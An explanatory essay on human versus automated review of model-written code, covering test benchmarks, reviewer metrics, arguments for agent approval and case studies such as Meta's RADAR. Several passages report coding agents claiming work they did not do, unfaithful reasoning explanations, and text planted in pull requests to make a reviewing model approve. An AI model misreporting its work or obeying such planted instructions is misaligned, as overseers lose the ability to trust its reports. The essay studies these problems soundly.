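# Human and automated review of model-written code: explanations, critique and tests of communication

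## What code review is, and what changes when a model writes the code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it is added to the team's shared code. It began as a formal procedure. In 1976 Michael Fagan described "code inspections" at IBM, a sequence of planning, preparation, inspection and follow-up that could take up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026). Over the following decades teams moved to a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read a small change on screen, when it suits them, and write comments next to the lines.

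Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now write a good deal of the code that goes through review, and they can also review code. Teams therefore have to decide who or what should review a model's code before anyone relies on it.

### From request to merge

Suppose a shop has two warehouses and wants a list of the products it keeps in both. The manager asks for a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) that takes two lists of product numbers and returns the numbers they have in common, each once, in ascending order. Apart from the shop, this is a real benchmark problem, and Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, printed a wrong answer that ChatGPT gave to it. In outline:

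```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line finds the common numbers and the third sorts them. The fourth line, which is easy to overlook, passes the sorted list through a set. A set is a Python collection with no duplicates and no guaranteed order, so this last step can undo the sorting.

The author, whether a person or a model, submits the function as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into (added to) the shared code base. The pull request includes a written description and a "diff" showing which lines the author added or removed. Automated tests usually run at this point. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewer's work, which comes next, into four stages: getting oriented, inspecting the change, discussing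 it with the author, and deciding whether to merge it.

Much of the evidence on model-written code comes from the hosting site GitHub. A reviewer there finishes a review by choosing to comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. A project can require approvals before a merge, and it can name owners for particular files, whom GitHub then automatically asks for a review. In the warehouse case, a reviewer who knows Python writes beside the last line that a set does not keep order, and requests changes. The author deletes the conversion and adds a test that would have exposed the fault, and the reviewer approves. If the author later rewrites the function, the reviewer can dismiss that approval, and the pull request then needs a new review, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

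### What review is for

Programmers most often name catching faults like that one as their main reason for code review, but it accounts for less of what reviewers write than programmers expect. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found this at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, for which they watched 17 developers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of the programmers. Another 39% chose improving the code, which means making correct code more readable or consistent, or removing unused parts. Keeping the team aware of changes came first for 9%, and sharing knowledge for 8%. Respondents also valued review as a source of alternative solutions and as a way to ensure that more than one person understands each part of the program.

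The comments themselves, however, were more often about improvements (29%) than defects (14%), which ranked fourth among nine categories. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and five concerned security. The warehouse fault would count as a logic error.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to reviewers' difficulty in understanding the code. Questions about what a change did and why were the second most common kind of comment, and the programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. About 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Reviewers who do not know the code often object to things they can judge without that knowledge, such as variable names.

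These figures describe one company more than a decade ago, and counting comments doesn't show their importance, since one comment about lost ordering may matter more than ten about names. Still, the figures complicate any plan to replace the human reviewer. A tool that found every defect would do the part of the job that programmers rank highest, but it might leave nobody on the team who knows how the warehouse function works.

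### What tests catch and what they miss

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Researchers judge model-written code this way because two correct programs can look very different, so comparing the code's text with a reference solution works badly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

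Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs passes every test. To estimate it they drew n programs for a problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If a model writes ten versions of the warehouse function and four pass, pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or about 67%. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 40%. Pass@1 is therefore the share of problems for which a model's single submitted program passes every test. A model that submits one program for each of the 164 problems and gets 123 through has a Pass@1 of 75%.

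The faulty warehouse function passes HumanEval's tests because their inputs lead to answers such as 2, 3 and 4, which Python happens to keep in ascending order inside a set. Liu and colleagues added a test in which both lists are 6, 8, 1, and the function returns 8, 1, 6, which is out of order. When they expanded the benchmark's tests eightyfold in this way, the pass rates of the 26 models they examined fell by up to 28.9%.

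Those models date from 2023, but the weakness persists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a recent effort in which strengthened tests rejected 19.71% of the patches (proposed fixes) that had passed before, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that passing a test does not show that a patch is correct, although failing one can show that it is wrong.

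Tests also err in the other direction. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark OpenAI researchers had recommended, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests let incomplete fixes through. Others enforced details that the request never mentioned. For example, a hidden test of this kind might fail the warehouse function for not printing a particular message when one list is empty. A test based on a mistaken request also can't reveal the mistake. The benchmark HumanEvalComm approaches this problem by checking whether a model asks questions before it writes code.

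Projects also want more from code than the right output. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of open-source projects judge 296 model-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, failure to solve the problem at all.

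The maintainers' judgments were also imperfect. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the same projects had merged, though the estimate of one half already accounts for this. The models, the newest from late 2025, had only one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism. The result is therefore stronger evidence that tests leave some problems unexamined than that models are unable to write acceptable changes.

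### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer can fail by missing faults or by reporting faults that are not there. Suppose the full pull request for the warehouse feature contains five real faults. An automated critic (a language model, alone or with tools, that judges code and reports faults in it) reports eight faults, four of which are real. Its precision, the share of reported faults that are real, is 4/8, or 50%. Its recall, the share of real faults it reported, is 4/5, or 80%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 62%.

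Precision and recall are each easy to game alone. Suppose the code has five faults. A critic that reports only the one it is sure of has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. A critic that makes fifty reports and includes all five faults has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, and someone has to read the 45 false reports. Their F1 scores are only 33% and 18%. Current tools balance precision and recall very differently. In the tests that *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports, the coding agent Codex had a precision of 28% and a recall of 5%, while Claude Code with one of its models had a precision of 7 or 8% and a recall above 20%.

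F1 gives a misleading variable name the same weight as a function that returns wrong answers, so *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) adds a version that counts a critical finding eight times as much as a minor one. These scores also depend on how a benchmark decides which faults are real. Many benchmarks use a list drawn up by experts, while *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) counts a suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it. When *CodeReviewBench* scored the same 11 tools both ways, the rankings by precision broadly agreed, but the rankings by F1 did not. An F1 score from one study is therefore a poor guide to how a tool would rank in another.

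Review can also turn a working program into a failing one, which is called a regression. For example, if the author had written the warehouse function correctly, a reviewer could break it by proposing the conversion to a set "to remove duplicates". If 70 of 100 programs work, and a reviewer repairs 12 of the broken ones but breaks 5 of the working ones, Pass@1 rises from 70% to 77%, even though five people have lost a working program.

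### When the writer is a model

Models produce more code than human colleagues do, in larger pull requests, but the harder change is to the conversation between reviewer and author. A reviewer can ask a colleague why the last line of a function is there, and learns over the years what that colleague tends to get wrong. Heander and colleagues observe that reviewers have neither advantage with a model, because it presents risky and trivial lines with the same confidence and the reasons it gives may be made up after the fact. When the researchers asked 17 practitioners to vote on which difficulties of reviewing such code were dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to trust.

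Experiments support the worry about reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts tests in which researchers planted an answer in a question and read the model's written reasoning. In one trigonometry problem, the model worked backwards from the planted answer to produce an intermediate value that would lead to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. A model that wrote the warehouse function might likewise explain that the final conversion guarantees unique numbers. That explanation sounds reasonable, though the numbers are already unique, but it may have had nothing to do with how the model produced the line.

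Descriptions of what the code does are better than descriptions of why. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared 23,247 pull requests by coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs on their own) with the agents' descriptions of them, and found a clear mismatch in 1.7%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because their automatic measure missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, but *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also finds that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes. The most common error was to claim work that the agent had not done, such as adding a test for the warehouse function when the diff contains no such test.

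A true description can still leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that an agent's closing summary mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of the omissions may be harmless, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects 339 false or unsupported claims from agents' reports, including overstated success and faulty technical explanations. Each was found because a user challenged the agent and it conceded, so the collection shows what kinds of false claims occur but not how often.

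The last difference is that the writer and the reviewer may be the same system, which has no real counterpart among people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects by who wrote the code and who commented first. An agent reviewed agent-written code in only 928 of them, and in 872 of those the same agent did both. This is called self-review, whether it happens in the same conversation or a fresh one. In cross-model review, a different model checks the code. The obvious worry about self-review is that a model that overlooked the behaviour of sets while writing will overlook it again while reading. Two different models might also both miss it, since they learn from much the same public code.

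### The arrangements to compare

Four ways of organising the work are in use or under serious discussion.

- A person reviews alone. This is the traditional arrangement and the plainest form of human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must read or approve a change before anyone merges it. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub does not let the person who asked its Copilot agent for a change supply the approval; a second person has to look.
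- A model reviews alone, and its approval is enough. Since September 2026 this has been an ordinary setting, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced. It is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files.
- A model reviews first and a person decides. Copilot's review works this way unless an administrator changes the setting: GitHub treats it as a comment, which does not count towards the required approvals.
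- One model writes and a second reviews, with the first revising its code in response. Monperrus favours a version of this in which people see a summary of what the models agreed on, and step in only when the models flag uncertainty or the change is risky.

Any of the four might have caught the fault in the last line of the warehouse function. To compare them, we need to know how many such faults each one catches and introduces for the human time it takes, and whether the team still understands its own code afterwards.

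## The case for replacing human reviewers with automated ones

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, makes the most direct argument for letting models approve code. He contends that coding agents are now good enough to make mandatory human review redundant. He bases three claims on earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

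### Three claims

The first claim is that agents can serve every purpose of review, at lower cost and in greater volume. A human reviewer mostly reads the diff. An agent can read the whole file, the tests, the history of each function and the project's documentation, then write a fix and run the tests without waiting for anyone to be free. An agent reviewing the warehouse function wouldn't need to know that sets lose their order, because it could run the function on a few lists and look at the results. Monperrus adds that agents can enforce naming conventions and search for known kinds of security weakness more systematically than a hurried colleague. They can also spread knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation with every merge.

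His second claim is that having people review agents' code is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors that are hard to notice when reading on a screen. Close reading takes so much effort that reviewers approve code because it looks plausible and passes the tests, and the team then believes that someone has checked it. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and reviewers under pressure read even less carefully. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though a company that sells automated review sponsored the survey.

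The third claim concerns the time and delay that human review involves. Developers in large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for a response. As agents catch more faults, fewer remain for a person to find, but review takes as much of that person's time as before. Monperrus holds that for routine changes the time and delay already outweigh the benefit.

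This claim depends on how often human reviewers catch serious faults that automated checks miss. Let c be the hours a human review takes, L the hours lost if a serious fault reaches users, and p the chance, per change, that the reviewer catches such a fault after the automated checks have missed it. Review saves time on average if p × L is greater than c. If a review takes half an hour and an escaped fault wastes 40 hours, the reviewer has to catch such a fault in more than 1 of every 80 changes. Monperrus gives figures for c but none for p, so his claim that human review is no longer worthwhile is a judgement rather than a measurement.

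### What people would still review

L is much larger for a payment system than for a help page, and Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. He also keeps it for any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. He considers an agent's approval sufficient for small features, bug fixes, updates to outside libraries and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

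The proposal is therefore milder than the paper's title, *The End of Code Review*, suggests, but it still covers most of a programming team's work. The warehouse function would probably count as a small feature, so no person would have to look at it.

### Five objections and his replies

Monperrus answers five objections. One is that a model may miss a fault and approve the change without showing doubt, whereas an unsure colleague would usually speak up. He proposes running several independent agents and requiring them to agree, and training reviewers to abstain when they are unsure. With three agents that each miss 30% of faults, requiring agreement would cut the share of faults missed to 2.7% if their mistakes were unrelated, but would leave it at 30% if they all missed the same faults. Requiring agreement also adds false alarms. If each agent wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, and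 the objections are unrelated, at least one agent will object to about 27% of good changes.

So whether his first reply works depends on the second objection, that models from the same family may share blind spots. In response, he recommends using frontier models specialised in security for the security approval. That doesn't address ordinary logic errors like the one in the warehouse function, and an earlier version of Monperrus's paper lists how reliably one agent can review another's code as an open research question. Experiments have since tested this, and the results have mixed implications for his plan.

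Someone could also plant text in a pull request to mislead the reviewing model, such as a code comment with an instruction to approve. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this and that human reviewers do not have this weakness. He asks organisations to treat it as a serious threat, which is sensible but does not answer the objection.

One objection is that only a person who understands the whole system can tell whether a change fits its long-term design. Monperrus answers that reviewers of individual changes seldom do this anyway, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are the better place for it. Monperrus can cite studies in which reviewers mostly commented on smaller matters, which supports the first point as far as written comments can show it. The argument also depends on teams actually holding the separate reviews.

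The last objection is that automated approval leaves nobody accountable when a change causes harm, and that models are poor judges of ethical questions, such as what privacy users can reasonably expect. Monperrus would have teams address these questions when they decide what to build, and again by monitoring the software in use. He also notes that automated tests and scanners already block releases without a named person responsible for each decision. But an agent's approval lets a change through rather than blocking it, and by making an exception for regulated code, Monperrus accepts that a person must sometimes be accountable for approvals.

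### Whether the evidence shows parity

Monperrus bases his claim that agents match human reviewers at finding defects mainly on two studies, from 2022 and 2023, which predate the coding agents he wants to put in charge. His summaries of the studies are also weaker than his conclusion. He describes one as finding comments of comparable quality "on a significant fraction of the evaluation set", and the other as finding that automated reviewers detect the same categories of defect that people look for. But a reviewer that found one logic error in ten would cover the same category as one that found nine. Models have improved greatly since 2022, so agents may well match human reviewers today, but these studies cannot establish that.

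Other citations also fit his claims loosely. To support his claim that AI security scanners outperform many manual reviewers, he cites a comparison of agents and professionals at penetration testing, which involves breaking into running systems rather than reading a proposed change for weaknesses. For his claim that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny, he cites a 2015 paper, which predates such code. He also relies on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, where the share that models resolve rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But models working on SWE-bench start from a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described.

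The first claim is weakest on people's knowledge of their own code. Monperrus lists team awareness among the goals that agents can meet, but gives no separate argument for it. An explanation written at merge time helps only if somebody reads it. He acknowledges that teams may lose the informal conversations that spread unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate. Some teams may accept this loss. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says that none of its members keeps a complete picture of the code in mind.

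The largest gap in the evidence, as Monperrus acknowledges, is the lack of a controlled comparison between agents and human reviewers. In the earlier version of his paper, he calls for one that uses changes with known faults and varies the type of fault, programming language and application. Without it, he writes, claims that agents are better or worse than human reviewers rest on proxy evidence.

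### Organisations that merge some changes without human review

Several organisations have gone ahead without such a comparison. The largest published case is Meta's RADAR system, which had merged more than 331,000 changes according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). An AI-written change has to pass three checks. Fixed rules first exclude certain code, including open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules. A risk model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default, only the safest 20% of AI-written changes go on, compared with the safest 5% of human-written ones, but the limit rises to 50% for kinds of automated task with a good record. Finally, a language model reads the change and accepts it only if every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence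 of at least 8 out of 10. An approved change waits for a while before it merges, so a person can still stop it.

Meta reverted (undid) RADAR's changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so a system that approved the same changes unread might also have a much better record than everything else. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that assignment was not random. They also say that safety held steady when Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. That would be stronger evidence, but they give only overall rates, not separate rates for before and after the threshold changed.

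PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers, through a system modelled on Meta's RADAR, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

The web-hosting company Vercel came closer to testing what human review adds. Before changing its rules, it found that 52% of approvals in one large code base came with no comment, and that reviewers had approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. A good change may deserve no comment, so these figures are not enough to support the claim by Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, that "mandatory review was already theater." Vercel then had a model label each pull request as high or low risk and let the low-risk ones merge without human review.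 It reverted none of the 671 that skipped review and 2 of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed anyway.

The two groups are not strictly comparable, because engineers could choose to ask for a review and may have done so when they had doubts. Even so, with no reverts in 671 changes, the true revert rate is unlikely to be above 0.6%. If reverts capture the serious faults, a human reviewer could have caught one in at most about 1 of every 170 such changes, well below the 1 in 80 in the earlier example. Vercel's results therefore support Monperrus's third claim for style changes and documentation. They are less relevant to his first, because the model that Phamous and colleagues describe sorts changes by risk and does not search them for faults. It also labels about 7% of changes affecting data integrity and 8% of security changes as low risk, although a separate rule still requires a person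 to review changes to files with designated owners.

Human reviewers used their time more effectively under the new rules. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and the share of high-risk reviews that included a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The only rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved. This is only one case, but it is the kind of failure that Monperrus's second claim predicts.

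Vercel also guarded against planted text. Its model has no tools and can return only one of two labels. The system strips out invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, and it never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. Phamous and colleagues say the worst outcome of a successful attack is that one low-risk change gets approved automatically, but an attacker would aim to get a dangerous change labelled low risk.

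The AI laboratories have gone further with their own products. At OpenAI, a team that began with three engineers built an internal product of about a million lines without writing any of the code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) writes in *Harness engineering* that "humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to," and that agents often merge their own work. He reasons that when agents produce changes this quickly, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." But his account weakens Monperrus's reply about architecture, because the agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their standards down as rules and had agents look for violations. Lopopolo says that nobody yet knows whether the design of such a system will stay coherent over years, and warns against assuming that the method works elsewhere without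 similar investment.

Anthropic's Claude Code team lets a classifier decide whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, treats "did a human read the code?" as an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by over 40%. The team has several other layers of checks, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of them. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every automated reviewer is the same model, and reports that in his own projects a second model found serious bugs in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had passed. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes a more traditional-sounding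 rule elsewhere at Anthropic, with human engineers "owning final approval".

Smaller firms describe similar arrangements. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, by Bates, reports that AI approved 500 pull requests at the messaging company Customer.io without a production incident, and that the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Stark explains that engineers at Ona, which makes coding agents, accepted 88% of the agent's review comments, which led the firm to ask whether the agent could approve some changes outright. That figure is close to a measure of precision, but the danger of letting an agent approve changes depends on its recall, the share of faults it catches. Ona also spent two weeks identifying changes that human reviewers had approved without adding anything else, which is better evidence for its policy.

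Some programmers would stop reading model-written code altogether. Robert C. Martin, who wrote the well-known programming book *Clean Code*, announced in July 2026 that he does not read his agents' code and instead constrains the agents with tests and other checks. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes him and notes that Martin has since retreated from part of that approach.

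### Measuring an automated reviewer's work

Most of these organisations judge their systems by reverts and incidents, which reveal a fault only after it has caused enough trouble for someone to act. In the earlier version of the paper, Monperrus proposes three measures that assess the review more directly. Agent review recall is the share of faults the agent finds, measured on faults that someone has planted or independently confirmed. Fix rate is the share of issues the agent reports that are resolved without human action. Escape rate is the share of faults that reach production despite the agent's approval.

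Suppose a month's changes contain 40 confirmed faults. The agent detects 30 of them and raises no false alarms, and 24 of the 30 are fixed automatically. Later tests catch six of the ten it missed, and the other four reach users. The agent's recall is 75% (30 of 40), its fix rate is 80% (24 of 30) and its escape rate is 10% (4 of 40). A team would need the same figures for human reviewers on the same code to learn whether the agent could replace them.

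None of the three measures counts false reports or regressions, so a team would have to track those too. An agent that reported ten nonexistent faults and changed the code to address each one would raise its fix rate.

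## The case for keeping a human reviewer, wholly or for part of the work

Reverts, incidents and recall measure only how well a reviewer finds faults. People who want to keep human review also value it because a colleague may know what the requester wanted, the team learns from the discussion, and a person is accountable for the result. Some conclude that a person must approve every change. Others would have a model review every change first and bring in a person where the risk justifies it.

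### Knowing what the requester wanted

Suppose the shop's manager wants the list of shared products to plan transfers between the warehouses. Everyone in the office knows that frozen goods can't be moved, but the request leaves this out. A function that returns every shared product matches the request, so a model that compares the two will find nothing wrong, while a colleague from the office might notice that the list shouldn't include frozen goods.

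Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the 195 who gave substantive answers about how communication had changed, 38% described having to reconstruct missing intent or context. One wrote that "AI does not have tacit knowledge, a human does."

However, a human reviewer from another team may know no more about frozen goods than the model does, and if the manager adds the rule to the request, a model can check it. The argument for a human reviewer is strongest for requirements that nobody thinks to write down. Monperrus would also leave changes that depend on such requirements to people, but a team can't easily pick them out in advance, since nothing in the request or the code marks them. That is a reason to have someone who knows the purpose look at every change.

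The PyTorch developer ezyang sees code review mainly as a way for colleagues to reach agreement (*Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, 2025). For example, models often add error handling for situations that can't occur in a particular system. ezyang could ask the model to remove it, but he raises it with the colleague who submitted the code because that colleague either didn't read it or has a different idea of what the system guarantees. Once the two agree, the colleague can have the model fix such problems without involving him. This argument supports human review where people's understanding may differ, but it doesn't extend to human approval of every line.

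### What a team learns from review

In *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network*, Dorner and Mendez (2025) used review records from Microsoft, Spotify, Trivago and three open-source projects to trace how information could pass between developers. They found that it could spread widely and quickly, even in the largest systems. The paths they traced followed the order of the discussions. If Ana and Ben discuss a change on Monday, and Ben and Carla discuss another on Tuesday, something Ana knows can reach Carla through Ben, but nothing Carla knows can reach Ana this way because Ana and Ben talked first.

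This is an upper limit because the simulation assumes that people pass on information at every opportunity, which *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify* (2024) calls unlikely in practice. Reviewers also see many files they never edit, but *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) reports no known evidence that seeing them reliably makes developers more fluent.

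The loss may matter more when a model has also written the code. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and points out that a developer can accept generated code without gaining the understanding that comes from writing it. If a model then reviews the code, nobody on the team may have studied it. The practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) recommend code review as a remedy, along with walkthroughs, rotating ownership and time set aside for sharing knowledge. A team that regularly did the other three would have less need for a person to approve each change.

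Meta has looked at this trade-off for RADAR, its system for merging low-risk changes automatically. Adams and colleagues judge it favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people typically review. They warn that this may not last as automation expands.

### Answering for a change

Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 software engineers, then ran four focus groups in which engineers reviewed code with one another and afterwards with a model. The engineers cared about quality partly out of personal standards and pride, and partly because colleagues would judge their work. When they reviewed code with one another, the group came to share responsibility for it. This did not happen with the model, and the researchers conclude that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM." *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) similarly found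 that engineers still felt responsible when a model reviewed their code, but to their own standards rather than to their peers.

A more capable model might change this effect a little, since Alami and colleagues attribute part of it to distrust of the model's feedback. But the model still wouldn't be a colleague whose respect the author could lose. Developers in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) also expected human oversight to continue partly because of their organisations' legal exposure.

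Open-source projects have begun to write rules for human involvement in AI-written code. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions. About 83% permit or encourage AI-written code, 67% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and 43% make the human contributor accountable. But these rules apply to the person who submits the change, so they support having a responsible human in the process, who could be the author of the change.

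### A test of models as approvers

Letting a model review first could save people time without removing them. GitHub, which sells Copilot, reports from interviews that developers who ran a Copilot review before opening a pull request cut the back-and-forth by about a third. Developers at Ericsson were less enthusiastic about a tool built on early Llama models and meant to relieve senior developers. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) reports that four of the nine developers who tried it for fifteen days said it saved them time.

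In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could trust a model to approve code. They used 492 Python programs that early versions of ChatGPT, Amazon CodeWhisperer and GitHub Copilot had written for HumanEval's 164 problems. Of these, 234 passed the benchmark's tests and 258 failed. The control group was HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, all of them correct.

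The reviewers were GPT-4o, in its November 2024 version, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each had to label a program correct or incorrect and return a corrected version, or the same code if it needed no change. Cihan and colleagues then ran the tests on whatever came back. They tried every combination with and without the problem description, three times each, and averaged the results. With the description, the results were:

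| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on the 492 model-written programs | 68.50% | 63.89% |
| Faulty programs repaired | 67.83% | 54.26% |
| Working model-written programs broken | 10.43% | 13.53% |
| Right verdicts on the 164 reference solutions | 42.07% | 66.67% |
| Reference solutions broken | 9.96% | 12.40% |

A reviewer who rejected all 492 programs would have been right 52% of the time, so even GPT-4o's verdicts were only moderately informative. GPT-4o also rejected 58% of the reference solutions.

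Both models did worse without the description. Gemini made inaccurate approval decisions on 44.44% of the model-written programs and broke 23.79% of the working ones. The study's highest rate for such regressions, 24.80% of correct programs, apparently comes from Gemini's attempts at the reference solutions without a description.

The suggestions still did more good than harm. Accepting everything GPT-4o suggested when given the description would have fixed about 175 faulty programs and broken about 24 working ones, raising the share of working programs from 48% to 78%.

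Some of the regressions may also be formatting errors. The models had to return their code inside a structured text format, and about 5% of the returned programs were marked incorrect because of indentation or formatting mistakes. A tool that edits files directly could avoid many of these. The scoring may also have penalised some good reviews. The faulty warehouse function passes HumanEval's tests, so a model that noticed the lost ordering would have been marked wrong.

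### The "Review Responsible"

Cihan and colleagues conclude that models are too unreliable to approve changes on their own, and propose a process they call "Human-in-the-loop LLM Code Review":

1. A model reviews every change. The author, rather than the model, makes any changes it suggests, so that a person remains accountable for them.
2. This repeats until the model has no more suggestions or reaches a limit that the organisation has set.
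3. A person called the "Review Responsible" decides whether the model's review is enough, given how critical or complex the change is. If it is, the change merges.
4. Otherwise, human reviewers examine the change. If they want something altered, the process starts again.

An author who understands the code can refuse a bad suggestion, which should prevent some regressions. But a model that rejects 58% of correct solutions would put many authors through needless rounds of revision, and each round could break something.

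The researchers did not test the process, and a lot depends on how the Review Responsible decides. Reading the code closely enough to judge it is already much of the work of reviewing it, while relying on the model's report means not learning about faults the model missed. The quickest sensible method is probably to check what the change affects and send anything that affects payments to a human reviewer, whatever the model found.

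### Whether newer models do better

Both reviewing models are now about two years old, and the programs they reviewed are older still. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports a similar test that included a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jin and Chen gave it a correct and a faulty program for each HumanEval problem, along with the problem description. When they asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, Claude accepted fewer than 1% of the faulty programs but rejected 36% of the correct ones. That is about half the 73% that GPT-4o rejected under the same conditions, but still too many for a model whose rejection would block a merge.

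Much newer models have had worse results elsewhere. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of wrong submissions and rejected 8% of correct ones, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% and rejected 58%. Reviewers can be scored by subtracting both error rates from 100%, so that random guessing scores zero. Opus 5.5 scores 15 and GPT-6 Astra scores 1, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 63 on Jin and Chen's HumanEval programs. The older model is unlikely to be so much better, so most of the difference probably comes from the material reviewed.

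The percentages from the 2025 study are therefore a poor guide to current models, and could overstate or understate their performance. Cihan and colleagues' advice to test a model on one's own code is still more useful. Their models, like Jin and Chen's, had to judge code by reading it, whereas current agents can also run it. The arguments about shared knowledge and accountability would apply even to a model that never missed a fault.

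### Signing for code without reading it

Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a developer who glances at a model's change and approves it. The change contains a division by zero. Despite the developer's approval, the program fails during enrolment and a student cannot enrol.

Accountability can mean that someone has to explain and repair a failure afterwards, which requires only a signature. It can also mean that people take more care because they expect to have to explain themselves, which is the effect Alami and colleagues describe. This second kind of accountability improves the code only if the person who signs reads it or finds some other good reason for confidence in it.

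*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that only people should have the authority to merge code, but it considers a case in which a developer approves a change because of a model's confident but misleading security report. If a security breach follows, it is hard to say who is liable.

Some experienced programmers already accept responsibility without close reading. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines four prominent practitioners who all keep responsibility for the outcome. Mitchell Hashimoto insists on thoroughly reviewing AI-written code by hand before it ships, while another says he no longer reads much code.

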